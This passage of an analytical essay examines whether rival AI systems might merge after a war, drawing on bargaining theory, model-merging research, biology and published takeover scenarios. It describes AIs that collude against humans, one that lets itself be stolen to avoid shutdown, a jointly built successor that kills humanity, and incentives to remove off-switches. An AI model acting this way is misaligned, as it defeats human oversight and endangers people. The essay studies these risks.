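Dai replied that nobody would have to write it down. The two systems might isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values, and M could then maximise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If some systems could not separate their values from the rest of their thinking, Dai expected them to lose out to systems that could, because those systems would be able to merge.

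The first part of this reply assumes that an AI system has a component that scores outcomes and would still work if someone removed it and connected it to another agent. Nobody has shown that today's systems contain such a component. Even if they do, A and B would have to understand both components well enough to put their scores on a common scale. The second part assumes that a system with separable values would be nearly as capable as one whose values can't be separated, which is also unknown.

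A and B could merge without utility functions by negotiating a written description of what M should value and then training M to follow it. This is closer to how people set up a joint institution, and probably the more realistic route for systems like today's. But A and B could no longer use Harsanyi's theorem to work out what form the compromise should take, and they would have to judge from M's behaviour whether the training had worked. Much of the advantage Dai saw in merging came from being able to verify an exact goal.

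Matthew Barnett, who writes on the future of AI, has a different objection. He accepts that AI systems will eventually coordinate better than people do, but expects this ability to improve gradually, starting from a point where no system can merge with another. People would then see power concentrating and could respond before it had gone far. He also thinks humans will hand over control of the world when AI systems are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, so humans would not have to deal with a perfectly united group of systems while still in charge.

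One critic answered that gradual improvement could still end in full mergers, so Barnett's argument is mainly about when mergers would happen and how much warning there would be. His deeper disagreement with Dai is about law. Barnett expects systems of law and trade to emerge among agents with different goals and unequal power, because even a powerful agent usually does better by working within the law than by fighting. If he is right, A and B might never need to merge, since they could get most of the benefits of merging through trade.

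Some people also doubt that bargaining would be easier for AI systems than for humans. In the same discussion, one participant argued that bargaining is a major obstacle to human cooperation, as when two children fight over a toy or two countries go to war. Dai thought enforcement was usually the greater obstacle. Large companies, for example, lose productivity to shirking and office politics because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop.

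Dai also described two countries that both know the first has a 0.9 probability of winning a war between them. They could avoid the losses of a war by rolling a ten-sided die for the same stakes. But if nothing forces the first country to accept the result, it will fight anyway if it loses the roll. Its chance of taking over the second country then rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the second country would be foolish to agree to the roll.

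The example supports Dai on enforcement, but it makes bargaining look too easy. The two countries want the same prize and agree about who would probably win, so the terms of a fair lottery are obvious. A and B would have to agree on a common scale for their goals, how much weight to give each goal, and each side's chances in a war, and both could gain by lying about all of these. A reliable way to read each other's goals would help with bargaining as well as enforcement. Without one, a jointly built successor might faithfully carry out a bargain that one side won by deceit.

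### Systems that humans can shut down

Many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut them down or change how they work. The 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* raised a further difficulty for AI safety, which is that a corrigible system seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible or is corrigible in a different way.

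Suppose A's developers can switch A off, but nobody can switch off B. If M has an off switch, the people who control it could stop all work on the forests, so B would be giving them a power over its goal that they didn't have before. If M has no off switch, A's developers lose control of everything A owned. Changing how much weight M gives each goal doesn't solve this, because the two sides disagree about who may overrule M as well as what it should build.

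If merging brings large advantages, corrigible systems, which let people correct them or shut them down, would be at a disadvantage against systems that can combine freely. This could create pressure to remove off switches during a war, when falling behind is most dangerous. Dai concluded that a method for making AI safe and competitive would also have to preserve the AI's ability to coordinate with other systems.

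The difficulty is smaller if both systems are corrigible. Their developers could agree that M will shut down when either developer asks, or only when both do. That would require an agreement between people as well as one between machines, and in a war the developers might be enemies too. If A really accepted human control, it would have to ask its developers before merging with anything.

### Averaging the parameters of neural networks

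Engineers already combine neural networks with a technique called model merging, which is easy to confuse with Dai's proposal. They average each parameter (a number set by training) in one network with the matching parameter in the other, producing a single network of the same size.

Simply averaging the weights of two networks usually works only if both started from the same trained model. Suppose one network has learned to detect horizontal edges with its first internal unit and vertical edges with its second, and another has learned the reverse. Both work well, but averaging them turns each unit into a blend of two detectors that does neither job properly. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that simple averaging of independently trained networks typically causes a catastrophic loss of performance. Networks that start from the same trained model avoid this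 problem because their corresponding units start with the same roles.

Networks that share part of their training can have their weights averaged with negligible loss, as *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) explains, while those from different starting points first need their units aligned. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) found that existing methods overwhelmingly assume the same starting point and the same design. This kind of merging works best between related networks, much as a fraternal transition unites related organisms.

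Recent work has loosened the requirement. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, took pairs of independently trained networks with identical designs. They adjusted the parameters of both without changing either network's behaviour, searching for versions that would mix well. They then measured the loss barrier, which is the error of the worst mixture minus the average error of the two originals.

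| Network | Plain averaging | Earlier method of matching units | Li and Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia language model, 160 million parameters | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia language model, 410 million parameters | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia language model, 1 billion parameters | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Large image classifier (ViT-L) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |

A common ancestor is no longer strictly necessary, even for networks with a billion parameters. Scale alone does not determine whether the method works. The barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of similar size. Li and Shen say that networks with different designs or substantially different training objectives remain difficult cases. Rival systems from different developers could easily differ in both.

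Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, combined small networks by reordering their units and then adding the parameters together. They chose the order that would make the two sets of calculations interfere as little as possible, rather than one that would make the networks' units resemble each other. This worked even for networks trained on different data, such as one that recognised handwritten digits and one that recognised items of clothing. The combined network's score for each possible answer was roughly the sum of the two original networks' scores.

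One agent could combine two AI systems' goals by maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. If system A valued telescopes and system B valued trees, the agent would look for a plan that served both, such as building telescopes in the desert and planting trees where it rains. Mixing the outputs of the two systems' networks would not combine their goals. If A's network favoured building a telescope on a certain hill and B's favoured planting trees there, the mixed network might build the telescope on some days and clear it away for trees on others.

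The mixing proportions do not correspond to goal weights either. In the case that Ito and colleagues analyse, where the two calculations do not interfere, mixing parameters 60 to 40 multiplies the first network's relative influence by 1.5 at every layer. After ten layers, its scores would count about 58 times as much as the second's. If A and B agreed to share influence 60 to 40 and averaged their parameters in that ratio, B would have almost no influence on what the new network did.

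## Whether war between rivals leads to a merger

A and B can build M only if the war leaves both able to negotiate, which it may not. If A bombs every data centre that runs B, the war ends in elimination, and most of what B held is lost too. If A captures the data centres and sets them to work on star maps, the war ends in absorption. The war ends in merger only if a single agent then pursues a compromise between the two goals. The fighting can also stop with a treaty or a stalemate that leaves both sides armed.

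Organisms don't have goals in the way that A and B do, so we apply these three endings to biology using the closest substitute, which is descent. In elimination, one side's line dies out. In absorption, one side's body or workers may live on, but only the other side leaves descendants, as when one sea squirt's cells take over its neighbour's reproductive organs. In merger, both lines go on reproducing as parts of one body or colony.

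### Amoebae that came to need an infection

In 1966 the biologist Kwang Jeon was growing *Amoeba proteus*, a large single-celled organism, at the State University of New York at Buffalo when his cultures began to die. The writer Frank Ryan tells the story in a 2002 book, excerpted on AbeBooks. Jeon found an unknown bacterium in the dying cells, and when he infected healthy amoebae with it, they died too. Most of the amoebae died because the bacteria resisted digestion, multiplied until they killed their host, and then escaped to infect others.

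A few amoebae survived with tens of thousands of bacteria living inside them, and Jeon kept their descendants alive for decades. The number of bacteria in each amoeba fell from as many as 160,000 to about 45,000, and the bacteria lost the ability to grow outside their host. The infected amoebae grew faster than uninfected ones, but starvation, overfeeding, crowding and small changes in temperature harmed them more easily. In 1972, six years after the outbreak, Jeon reported that the amoebae could no longer live without the bacteria.

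Lorch and Jeon (1980), in *Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes*, tested this dependence by growing infected amoebae at 26.5°C, which rid them of their bacteria. The amoebae lost their viability. Injecting fresh bacteria rescued them, but not if they had been deprived for a long time. To locate the damage, Lorch and Jeon moved nuclei between cells. A nucleus from a deprived amoeba still worked in the cytoplasm (the rest of the cell) of a normal one, but a new nucleus could not revive deprived cytoplasm, so the lasting damage was in the cytoplasm.

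The bacteria also quickly changed the nucleus. In *Nuclear Lethal Effect and Nucleocytoplasmic Incompatibility Induced by Endosymbionts in Amoeba proteus*, Lorch and Jeon (1982) transplanted nuclei from uninfected amoebae into infected cells whose own nuclei they had removed. Within one to ten cell cycles, a significant number of the transplanted nuclei had become lethal to the strain they came from. In *Symbiont-Induced Strain-Specific Lethal Effect in Amoebae*, Lorch, Kim and Jeon (1985) injected fluid from infected cells into uninfected amoebae of the original strain. The injected amoebae died, apparently because of a large protein in the fluid.

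The bacteria may have created the dependence themselves. Jeon told Ryan that the bacteria somehow suppress a gene the amoeba would normally need, and that they probably supply the missing enzyme. Kim, Na and Jeon (1994), in *Bacterial endosymbiont-derived lipopolysaccharides and a protein on symbiosome membranes*, present evidence that the bacteria also produce molecules that help stop the amoeba from digesting them.

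Jeon's case is a merger by the test of descent, since both lines still reproduce and neither can do so alone. It is good evidence that a lethal conflict can lead to a merger in years rather than millions of years. But Jeon had many amoebae, so nearly all of them could die and a few tolerant ones could still found a new strain. A war between A and B would be a single encounter, with no other As and Bs to try again if they destroyed each other. Jeon also protected the survivors, and Ryan thinks they might have been too fragile to last in nature.

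### Termites and captive bacteria

Termite colonies can fuse after a battle. The dampwood termite *Zootermopsis nevadensis* nests in rotting logs, where neighbouring colonies run into each other. For *Nonrelatives inherit colony resources in a primitive termite*, Johns and colleagues (2009) staged such encounters between unrelated colonies. Kings and queens died, and the survivors of both colonies then lived together as one. Genetic tests showed that the new breeders could come from either colony or from both.

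The same kind of fight can therefore end in something resembling a merger, where both colonies supply breeders and both lines continue, or in absorption, where only one colony supplies breeders and the other's workers raise unrelated young.

Workers in this species have a reason to accept the fusion. They can still become breeders, so the death of a king or queen gives them a chance to inherit a nest. Many of these workers survive the fight, which kills the breeders who would lose most by sharing the colony.

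A war would not have this effect on A and B if every copy of A had the same goal, because destroying the copy that gives the orders would leave thousands of others pursuing star maps. The termites are a better model for a coalition of systems with different aims, since some of those systems might do well under new leadership.

The bacteria that live inside insects and other hosts raise a different doubt. Keeling and McCutcheon (2017) argue in *Endosymbiosis: The feeling is not mutual* that these partnerships are often closer to exploitation than to the mutual benefit biologists commonly describe. On their account, the host uses the symbiont for as long as it is useful. *Buchnera* fits this description fairly well. It feeds its aphid, the aphid limits its numbers, and it has lost so many genes that it can't live outside the aphid.

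Who benefits can also change with circumstances. National Geographic's *The Bacteria That Turn Amoebas Into Farmers* (2015) describes amoebas that carry bacteria. These amoebas produce fewer spores than amoebas without bacteria when food is plentiful, but they do better when it is scarce because they can take the bacteria to new places. McCutcheon, who reviewed the research, said it showed how little separates a harmful partner from a helpful one.

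Mitochondria are the hardest case to classify. A biologist can call them a merger because their line has continued, or a capture because the cell's nucleus controls most of what they do. For the AI systems A and B, only who controls whom matters, however many copies of B are still running.

### How war enlarged human states

Human history is the best-recorded case of rival groups combining into larger ones through war. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, argues that war was a main cause of the growth of large states. In his account, groups whose customs and institutions let many people cooperate tended to defeat groups without them, so those customs and institutions spread.

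Turchin, Currie, Turner and Gavrilets tested the idea in *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013) by simulating Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. In the simulation, horse-based military technology spread from the Eurasian steppe and intensified war wherever it arrived, which favoured the institutions that hold large states together. The simulation accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in where large states actually arose. In a 2022 study, Turchin and colleagues compared 17 possible causes of social complexity using Seshat, a database of past societies. The best explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry.

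Critics have attacked both the data and the theory. In 2021 the Seshat researchers retracted an earlier paper, on religion and social complexity, after other scholars showed that its result depended on how it treated missing records. That paper made a different claim, but gaps in the evidence for early societies affect any study of this kind. The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the wider theory that competition between groups made people willing to sacrifice themselves for their group. He points out that men in stateless societies usually avoid serious risks in battle, and often desert unless others shame or punish them. Cavalry may also be a result of a state's size rather than a cause of it, since a large, rich state can afford more cavalry.

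Even if Turchin is right, these wars did not create individuals in the biological sense. Conquered peoples kept having children, speaking their own languages and pursuing their own interests, and many broke away when the state weakened. Turchin has devoted much of his work to explaining why large states fall apart.

Most of this growth came through conquest, so it is closer to absorption than to merger, though the absorption was seldom complete. An emperor needed the people he had conquered to farm, pay taxes and fight, and he couldn't rewrite what they wanted, so they had some bargaining power. AI faction A would need B's factories but might not need B, because A could erase B's software and run the machines itself. That makes complete absorption easier for an AI faction than it was for an empire, and gives the stronger side less reason to offer a merger.

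### Why rivals might prefer a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so rational rivals should be able to find a deal they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars happen anyway.

Suppose A and B both want machines worth $20 trillion. If they fought, the winner would take everything, A would have a 0.9 chance of winning, and the war would cost each side $1 trillion. Fighting is therefore worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = $17 trillion to A and 0.1 × 20 − 1 = $1 trillion to B. If A takes any amount between $17 trillion and $19 trillion and leaves the rest to B, both do better than they would by fighting.

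The range is 2 wide because a deal saves the total of 2 that A and B would use up by fighting. A range like this exists at any odds, as long as A and B agree on the odds, can divide the prize and don't enjoy gambling for its own sake.

This reasoning doesn't require a merger. A could take 18 and leave 2 to B, and the two could remain separate powers with separate goals. A merger becomes attractive when they can't trust the division to last.

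### Promises the stronger side would break

Fearon's main explanations for war are that rivals can't commit to keeping a deal and that they hide information from each other. Dai's lottery illustrates the first. If A and B drew lots for the whole $20 trillion with the same odds as the war, and both respected the result, the draw would be worth $18 trillion to A and $2 trillion to B. But if A lost the draw, it would have nothing, while attacking would still be worth $17 trillion, so A would gain by breaking the deal.

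| Outcome | Chance that B loses everything | Worth to A ($ trillion) | Worth to B ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.90 | 17 | 1 |
| A takes 18, B takes 2 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Lottery that both respect | 0.90 | 18 | 2 |
| Lottery, then A attacks if it loses | 0.99 | 19.7 | 0.1 |

Fighting immediately is worth ten times as much to B as a lottery that A would not respect. B therefore refuses the lottery, and both sides suffer losses in a war that neither wanted.

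Dividing the machines is safer, because A would be worse off attacking as long as its chance of winning stayed at 0.9. War would be worth 17 to A, and it already has 18. But the division itself might make A stronger. Suppose A's share includes most of the chip factories, and after two years its chance of winning has risen to 0.98. War is then worth 0.98 × 20 − 1 = 18.6 to A, more than it holds, so A can credibly demand more. War would by then be worth less than nothing to B, so B might have to give up everything. If B foresees this, it may prefer to fight now, while war is still worth 1 to it.

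A completed merger would remove this problem, because there would be no separate A left to attack. But the sides have to disarm first, and human experience suggests that this is very hard. Barbara Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), reports that from 1940 to 1990, negotiations ended 55 per cent of wars between states but only 20 per cent of civil wars. After a war between states, each side can go home and keep its army. Enemies in a civil war usually have to give up their forces and live under one government, while nobody can enforce the terms. Walter found that their promises became believable only when an outside power guaranteed them.

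A and B would be in the position of civil-war enemies if they tried to merge, and of neighbouring states if they signed a treaty. So a treaty would be easier to reach, but a completed merger might last longer.

### Hidden strength

A and B may also disagree about who would win. Suppose A doesn't know whether B is weak or strong. A has its 0.9 chance of winning if B is weak, but only a 0.6 chance if B is strong. War is then worth 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 to a weak B and 0.4 × 20 − 1 = 7 to a strong one.

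A can make a cautious offer or a tough one. If it demands 13 and leaves 7, either kind of B will accept. If it demands 19 and leaves 1, a weak B will accept, but a strong B will fight, and war against a strong B is worth only 0.6 × 20 − 1 = 11 to A. Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B is strong. The tough demand is worth

(1 − q) × 19 + q × 11 = 19 − 8q,

which is more than 13 whenever q is below 0.75. If A thinks the two possibilities equally likely, it makes the tough demand, expects 15 from it on average, and accepts an even chance of war. A is behaving rationally, yet if B turns out to be strong, both of them would have preferred to divide the machines 12 to 8.

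A strong B could try to prevent the war by telling A how strong it is, but a weak B would make the same claim to raise its share from 1 to 7. Proving its strength might also weaken B. If B's advantage is a flaw it has found in A's software, showing A the flaw lets A repair it. Inspection could reveal much of what A and B hold, but each would be reluctant to let the other inspect weapons that work only while they stay secret.

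### Two published scenarios

Two forecasts describe in detail how rival AI systems might reach a deal. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a story about AI development over the following few years, with two alternative endings, and say that much of it is guesswork. In the ending where nobody slows the race down, an American system called Agent-5 and a Chinese rival both secretly have goals that their developers did not intend. The two systems have different goals but agree to support each other against humans.

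Each system persuades its own government to build new weapons, and by 2029 both countries are heavily armed. The governments then accept the systems' peace plan. A jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace both systems and supposedly care about the people of both countries. In reality it pursues a compromise between the two systems' own goals. With no rival left, it kills almost everyone in 2030.

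Consensus-1 is very close to M. In the story, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that A and B could hand over power safely if each side replaced its old system in stages while the other watched. If one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own machines that already run the successor, as well as all of its enemy's machines. Hiding data centres would also be risky, because the successor would search for them.

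In the case of A and B, who hold 60 and 40 per cent of the machines, this makes the staged handover safer than it first appears. A would be outnumbered once more than a sixth of the machines had been replaced. If it attacked after 30 per cent had been replaced, it would have 42 per cent of all machines on its side and 58 per cent against it. B is in most danger at the beginning, when A still has a majority and M is too small to matter.

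The second scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes some assumptions of the first. It contains several unions, which show how loosely people use the word "merger". Two American companies combine in October 2027. Shareholders of the smaller one receive 40 per cent of the new company, and their chief executive becomes its president, but the new company keeps only the larger partner's model, Elara-3. The union therefore preserves the shareholders' interests but not the goals of the abandoned model.

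In the same month, the American system Agent-4, which expects its developers to shut it down, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It then starts working with the leading Chinese system in what AI Futures Project compares to a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working together. But this is an alliance in the terms used here, since each system keeps its own goal and they cooperate because neither can seize power alone.

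The story's main conflict ends in December 2027, after a drone attack on a data centre and threats of nuclear war. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, now called Deep-2, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. They offer Elara-3 the earth if it shares the rest of the universe with them. The three systems then design their own version of Consensus-1 to enforce the deal.

| | Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI Futures Project |
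|---|---|---|
| Rival systems in the deal | Two | Three |
| Conflict before the deal | Arms race, no war | Cyberattacks and a drone strike |
| Purpose of Consensus-1 | To pursue a mixture of both goals | To enforce a treaty |
| Division of space | Not specified | 50, 25 and 25 per cent |
| The original systems | Replaced | Continue with their own goals |
| Ending | Merger | Treaty with a built-in enforcer |

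The second Consensus-1 is more like a police force than a merged agent. The systems need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. For the first few months, the treaty relies on shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and cutting the fast connections between the remaining chips, which are cruder measures but easy for inspectors to verify. Devices that let auditors check what servers are doing then replace the limits on connections, and data centres gradually come back into use. The treaty could collapse at any time during this transition.

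The two stories are not independent evidence that such deals are likely, because the second took Consensus-1 from the first. The second story's author tried an ending without Consensus-1, ran into problems, and was unsure whether they reflected something real or a lack of imagination. He also let the treaty hold partly because a world war would have been harder to describe. In both stories the systems make their deal to avoid a full-scale war, so neither shows a merger following one.

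### Doubts about the deal

Gatlen, who wrote a long response to the first scenario, thinks the two systems would have good reasons to cooperate but might be unable to. If Agent-5 is much more capable than the Chinese system, the weaker one can't tell whether Agent-5 has hidden something in the successor's design. It would have to demand better terms to make up for the risk, and Agent-5 might not accept them. Buyers of used cars have a similar problem. If they can't tell good cars from bad, they offer less for all of them, and owners of good cars may refuse to sell.

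This objection applies strongly to A and B because the checks a merger needs are limited by the weaker side's ability to carry them out. It matters less if A and B are close in ability or can keep M's design simple.

The two systems would also have to work out how to give a successor a particular goal. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible today, but argue that anyone who can make a superintelligent system follow its developers' specification can make one follow a treaty. Gatlen doubts, as Ngo did, that anyone could easily separate a system's values from the rest of its network. He estimates a roughly 90 per cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values accurately, though he describes his figures as intuitions. During such a delay, humans might become suspicious or another developer might build a more capable system.

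Gatlen suggests that rather than fight, Agent-5 and the Chinese system might prefer to hold a lottery to decide which of them is deleted. He imagines a war that has a 50 per cent chance of destroying both, a 40 per cent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10 per cent chance of leaving the Chinese system in control. A lottery that gave Agent-5 an 80 per cent chance of winning and the Chinese system a 20 per cent chance would double each side's chance of survival. The two systems would not have to combine their goals or design a successor.

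Gatlen recognises that this lottery has the same weakness as the one between A and B. If Agent-5 would attack after losing the draw, the Chinese system would survive only by winning both the draw and the war, a chance of 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent. Fighting at once would give it a 10 per cent chance. For the lottery to work, each side would have to be sure that the loser would disappear, without giving the other the power to delete it early.

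### When fighting helps and when it hurts

Fighting can bring a settlement closer because it gives evidence of strength that is hard to fake. In the earlier case, where A thinks B is equally likely to be weak or strong, suppose they fight a single skirmish at the same odds as the whole war. A strong B would win it with probability 0.4 and a weak B with probability 0.1. If B wins, A's estimate of the probability that B is strong rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. A does better by being cautious once that estimate passes 0.75, so A offers B 7 and the war can end.

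If A wins the skirmish instead, its estimate falls to 0.4. It keeps demanding 19, and a strong B fights on until further battles change A's mind. Branislav Slantchev's *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003) models states that bargain while they fight. They learn from both and settle once they have little more to learn from fighting, before either state has won outright.

A few battles might therefore give A and B a shared view of their strength, which would help them agree on goal weights. But a battle doesn't show what the enemy wants, or whether it has hidden a preference in the design of M. Both sides will also have spent the war deceiving each other and hiding reserves from attack, so each would have more reason than before to doubt the other's account of what it held and valued, yet would have to trust that account to merge.

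Long wars also tend to destroy the weaker side's bargaining power. Suppose B has lost most of its forces, A's chance of winning has reached 0.99, and finishing the war would cost A only $0.1 trillion. With the same $20 trillion at stake, war is worth $19.7 trillion to A, so B can hope for at most $0.3 trillion in a deal. A has little reason to give B's goal any weight in a successor when it can take nearly everything by itself.

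B could still threaten to wreck its factories or erase research that A needs, so that A would get them intact only through a deal. Such a threat works best while B still controls the factories and A believes B would carry it out. The best time for a merger is probably after the first battles have corrected false beliefs about strength, but before one side can win the war with few further losses.

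Wars can also bring rivals together by giving them a common enemy. Hanover and Bavaria both fought on the losing side against Prussia in 1866. Prussia annexed Hanover, which resembles absorption. Bavaria kept its independence, allied itself with Prussia and fought beside it against France in 1870. It joined the new German Empire in 1871 but kept its own king and, in peacetime, command of its own army. This was closer to a merger, though the empire was a state made up of many people, not a single agent.

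Agent-4 and its Chinese ally join forces for a similar reason in the second scenario, because each, acting alone, would probably lose to the United States. A and B would have had the same incentive earlier in their war, while a stronger third faction threatened them both. Once that faction is gone, each is the other's only threat.

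## Designed agents, natural selection and the number of survivors

Natural selection produced every merger in the biological record, and it cannot favour a trait for its later benefits. Two rival AI systems, by contrast, could plan a merger years ahead.

### Planning ahead

Suppose organisms with a mechanism against cheating have 5 per cent fewer offspring for 50 generations, and then twice as many. If one organism in a thousand has the mechanism at the start, only about one in 13,000 has it when the benefit arrives. In a small population it would probably have vanished by then. But an agent that plans ahead only has to compare the total loss with the total gain. If shared locks on their machines reduced A's and B's output by 2 per cent for five years, and then saved them 4 per cent a year in defences, they would recover the loss after seven and a half years.

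Intense competition such as war discourages such long-term investments, even by agents that understand their value. If A spends a tenth of its output on safeguards while B spends a tenth on extra weapons, B may win before the safeguards become useful. A and B could avoid this by investing in safeguards at the same rate, in steps small enough that neither falls far behind.

Foresight can also make a merger harder. Unlike the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, B could see that a series of small concessions would leave it dependent on its partner, and might refuse the first one. A planner can also choose when to cheat. A cancer cell divides whenever it can, which gives the body something to detect, but a remnant of A inside M could cooperate for years and cheat only when nobody could stop it. Controls that catch cheats in the act, such as honeybee policing, would be less effective against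 it.

So foresight removes only some of the biological conditions. A and B don't need to be related, because they can give M a single goal however different their own goals are. But until M is in control, they still need a way to stop either side from gaining at the other's expense, because their incentives are the same whether evolution or engineers produced A and B.

Deliberate search is usually faster than selection, too. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the two in a mathematical model of adaptation, which does not deal with mergers. In each generation either action *a* succeeds, with probability p, or action *b* does, and individuals that chose the wrong one leave no offspring. A lineage whose members all choose *a* dies out the first time *b* succeeds, so it pays a lineage to spread its bets. If a fraction f of its members choose *a*, and each successful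 member has m offspring, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when f equals p.

If *a* succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a lineage that splits evenly between the two actions grows about 18 per cent less per generation than one that splits 80 to 20. If the 80-to-20 lineage starts as one individual in a thousand, selection alone takes about 36 generations to make it as common as the other lineage, and about 72 if it starts as one in a million. Lo and Zhao also model individuals that pass on what they have learned, and agents that generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, the agents that test variants adapt fastest and selection alone is slowest.

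In their model, this speed can also be dangerous. If the agents test their variants against the wrong target, more searching brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. A and B could make this mistake when designing safeguards for M. They would test each design against the forms of cheating they could think of, so a design might pass every test and still fail against one that neither had imagined. Unlike honeybee policing, which has had to work against real cheats for millions of years, a safeguard for M would be new.

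### Whether AI systems evolve

If AI systems themselves evolved by natural selection, the biological conditions would apply to them directly, not just by analogy. Evolution requires only that things copy themselves or get copied, that the copies vary, and that some variants spread more than others because of inherited differences. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), modern AI systems already meet these requirements, since developers copy models, alter them and reuse the ones that perform well. Biologists and philosophers disagree about how closely this resembles evolution in nature.

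Müller, Steels and Szathmáry started the current debate in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans decide which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, systems spread in an open environment without human control, and those that spread best become common. They warn in the abstract that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. In one such system, a computer simulation called Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites.

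Müller and his co-authors think AI development is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, and they expect AI to evolve faster than organisms. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, an AI system could inherit improvements its predecessor acquired, and could design useful changes instead of relying on random mutations. Attempts to eliminate such systems might make them harder to control, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

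In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks it is much further off. A shorter version of his objection appeared in the *Proceedings* in July 2026. The objection builds on *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025), which compares today's AI systems to domesticated animals. Companies, customers and regulators favour obedient and helpful systems, so on this view selection makes AI less selfish.

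Much of the dispute concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, uses a language model to produce a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards open-ended evolution. Boudry replies that the agents reproduce only if they do well on coding tests that humans chose, which makes the process a form of breeding.

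Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about what happens when many people can copy and modify a model. They think this looks more like ecology than farming, because users may favour systems that hold attention or evade filters, and adversaries may favour systems that attack well. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, who took them in many different directions. He agrees that people with bad intentions could breed harmful AI, but he blames those people rather than blind evolution.

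Another argument is that selection could make AI systems harder to control. Developers select them for intelligence, which might help them escape, whereas farmers select cattle for milk or meat, which doesn't help the cattle escape. Boudry points out that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because skill at chess is no use for anything else, while skill at programming could help a system copy itself or get around its restrictions.

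In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by how they behave, and behavioral tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but think this ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Since the possible harm includes the collapse of human society, they want regulation before the danger is certain.

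Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits without understanding their genetics. That is true, but a breeder can usually tolerate one dangerous dog. He also objects that excessive precaution does harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides disagree more about urgency than about what to do.

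Boudry describes the present better. Systems that can copy themselves would also need inherited differences and many generations of undirected competition to become an evolving population. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did things OpenAI had not intended, but OpenAI had trained the models and started the runs. His argument is less reassuring about a war, because nobody would be selecting either side's systems to obey the other.

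Human control could also weaken gradually. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a mixed case in which humans decide which programs get computing resources, but the programs determine what their successors are like. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to have a measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

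None of these writers discusses a merger between AI systems. Szathmáry warns of a new major transition, but one in which evolvable AI replaces or dominates humans. Open Forum doubts that current trends are evidence even of that transition, because size and complexity also grow in ordinary evolution.

The debate still affects what A and B could do. If A were a population of evolving variants, any variant that gained machines by breaking a treaty would leave more copies, so A might be unable to keep its promises. A would have to suppress cheating among its own members before it could merge with another system. A designed system whose copies all share one fixed goal would be a more reliable partner.

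Boudry would question whether A and B could exist. He argues that the "goals" of digital systems are narrow targets that depend on context, unlike the lasting drives of animals, and that many AI products are loose collections of specialised models. If he is also right about future systems, there would be no lasting goals to combine. But his description fits a system that waits for a user's request better than an agent that works on one assignment for days, and A and B would have to be agents whose assignments never end.

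### Humans and AI as one individual

Bownds (2025), *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reproduces the opening of an article in which the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that as people and AI come to depend on each other, natural selection could begin to act on the combination. They imagine an AI system that spreads through a society's institutions, advising people and mediating between them. It would not reproduce, but would function as a unit and could modify its own code.

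*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a possible future in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information. Rainey and Hochberg call the idea speculative, but they see early signs of it in AI's influence on whom people meet, what jobs they get and what education they receive.

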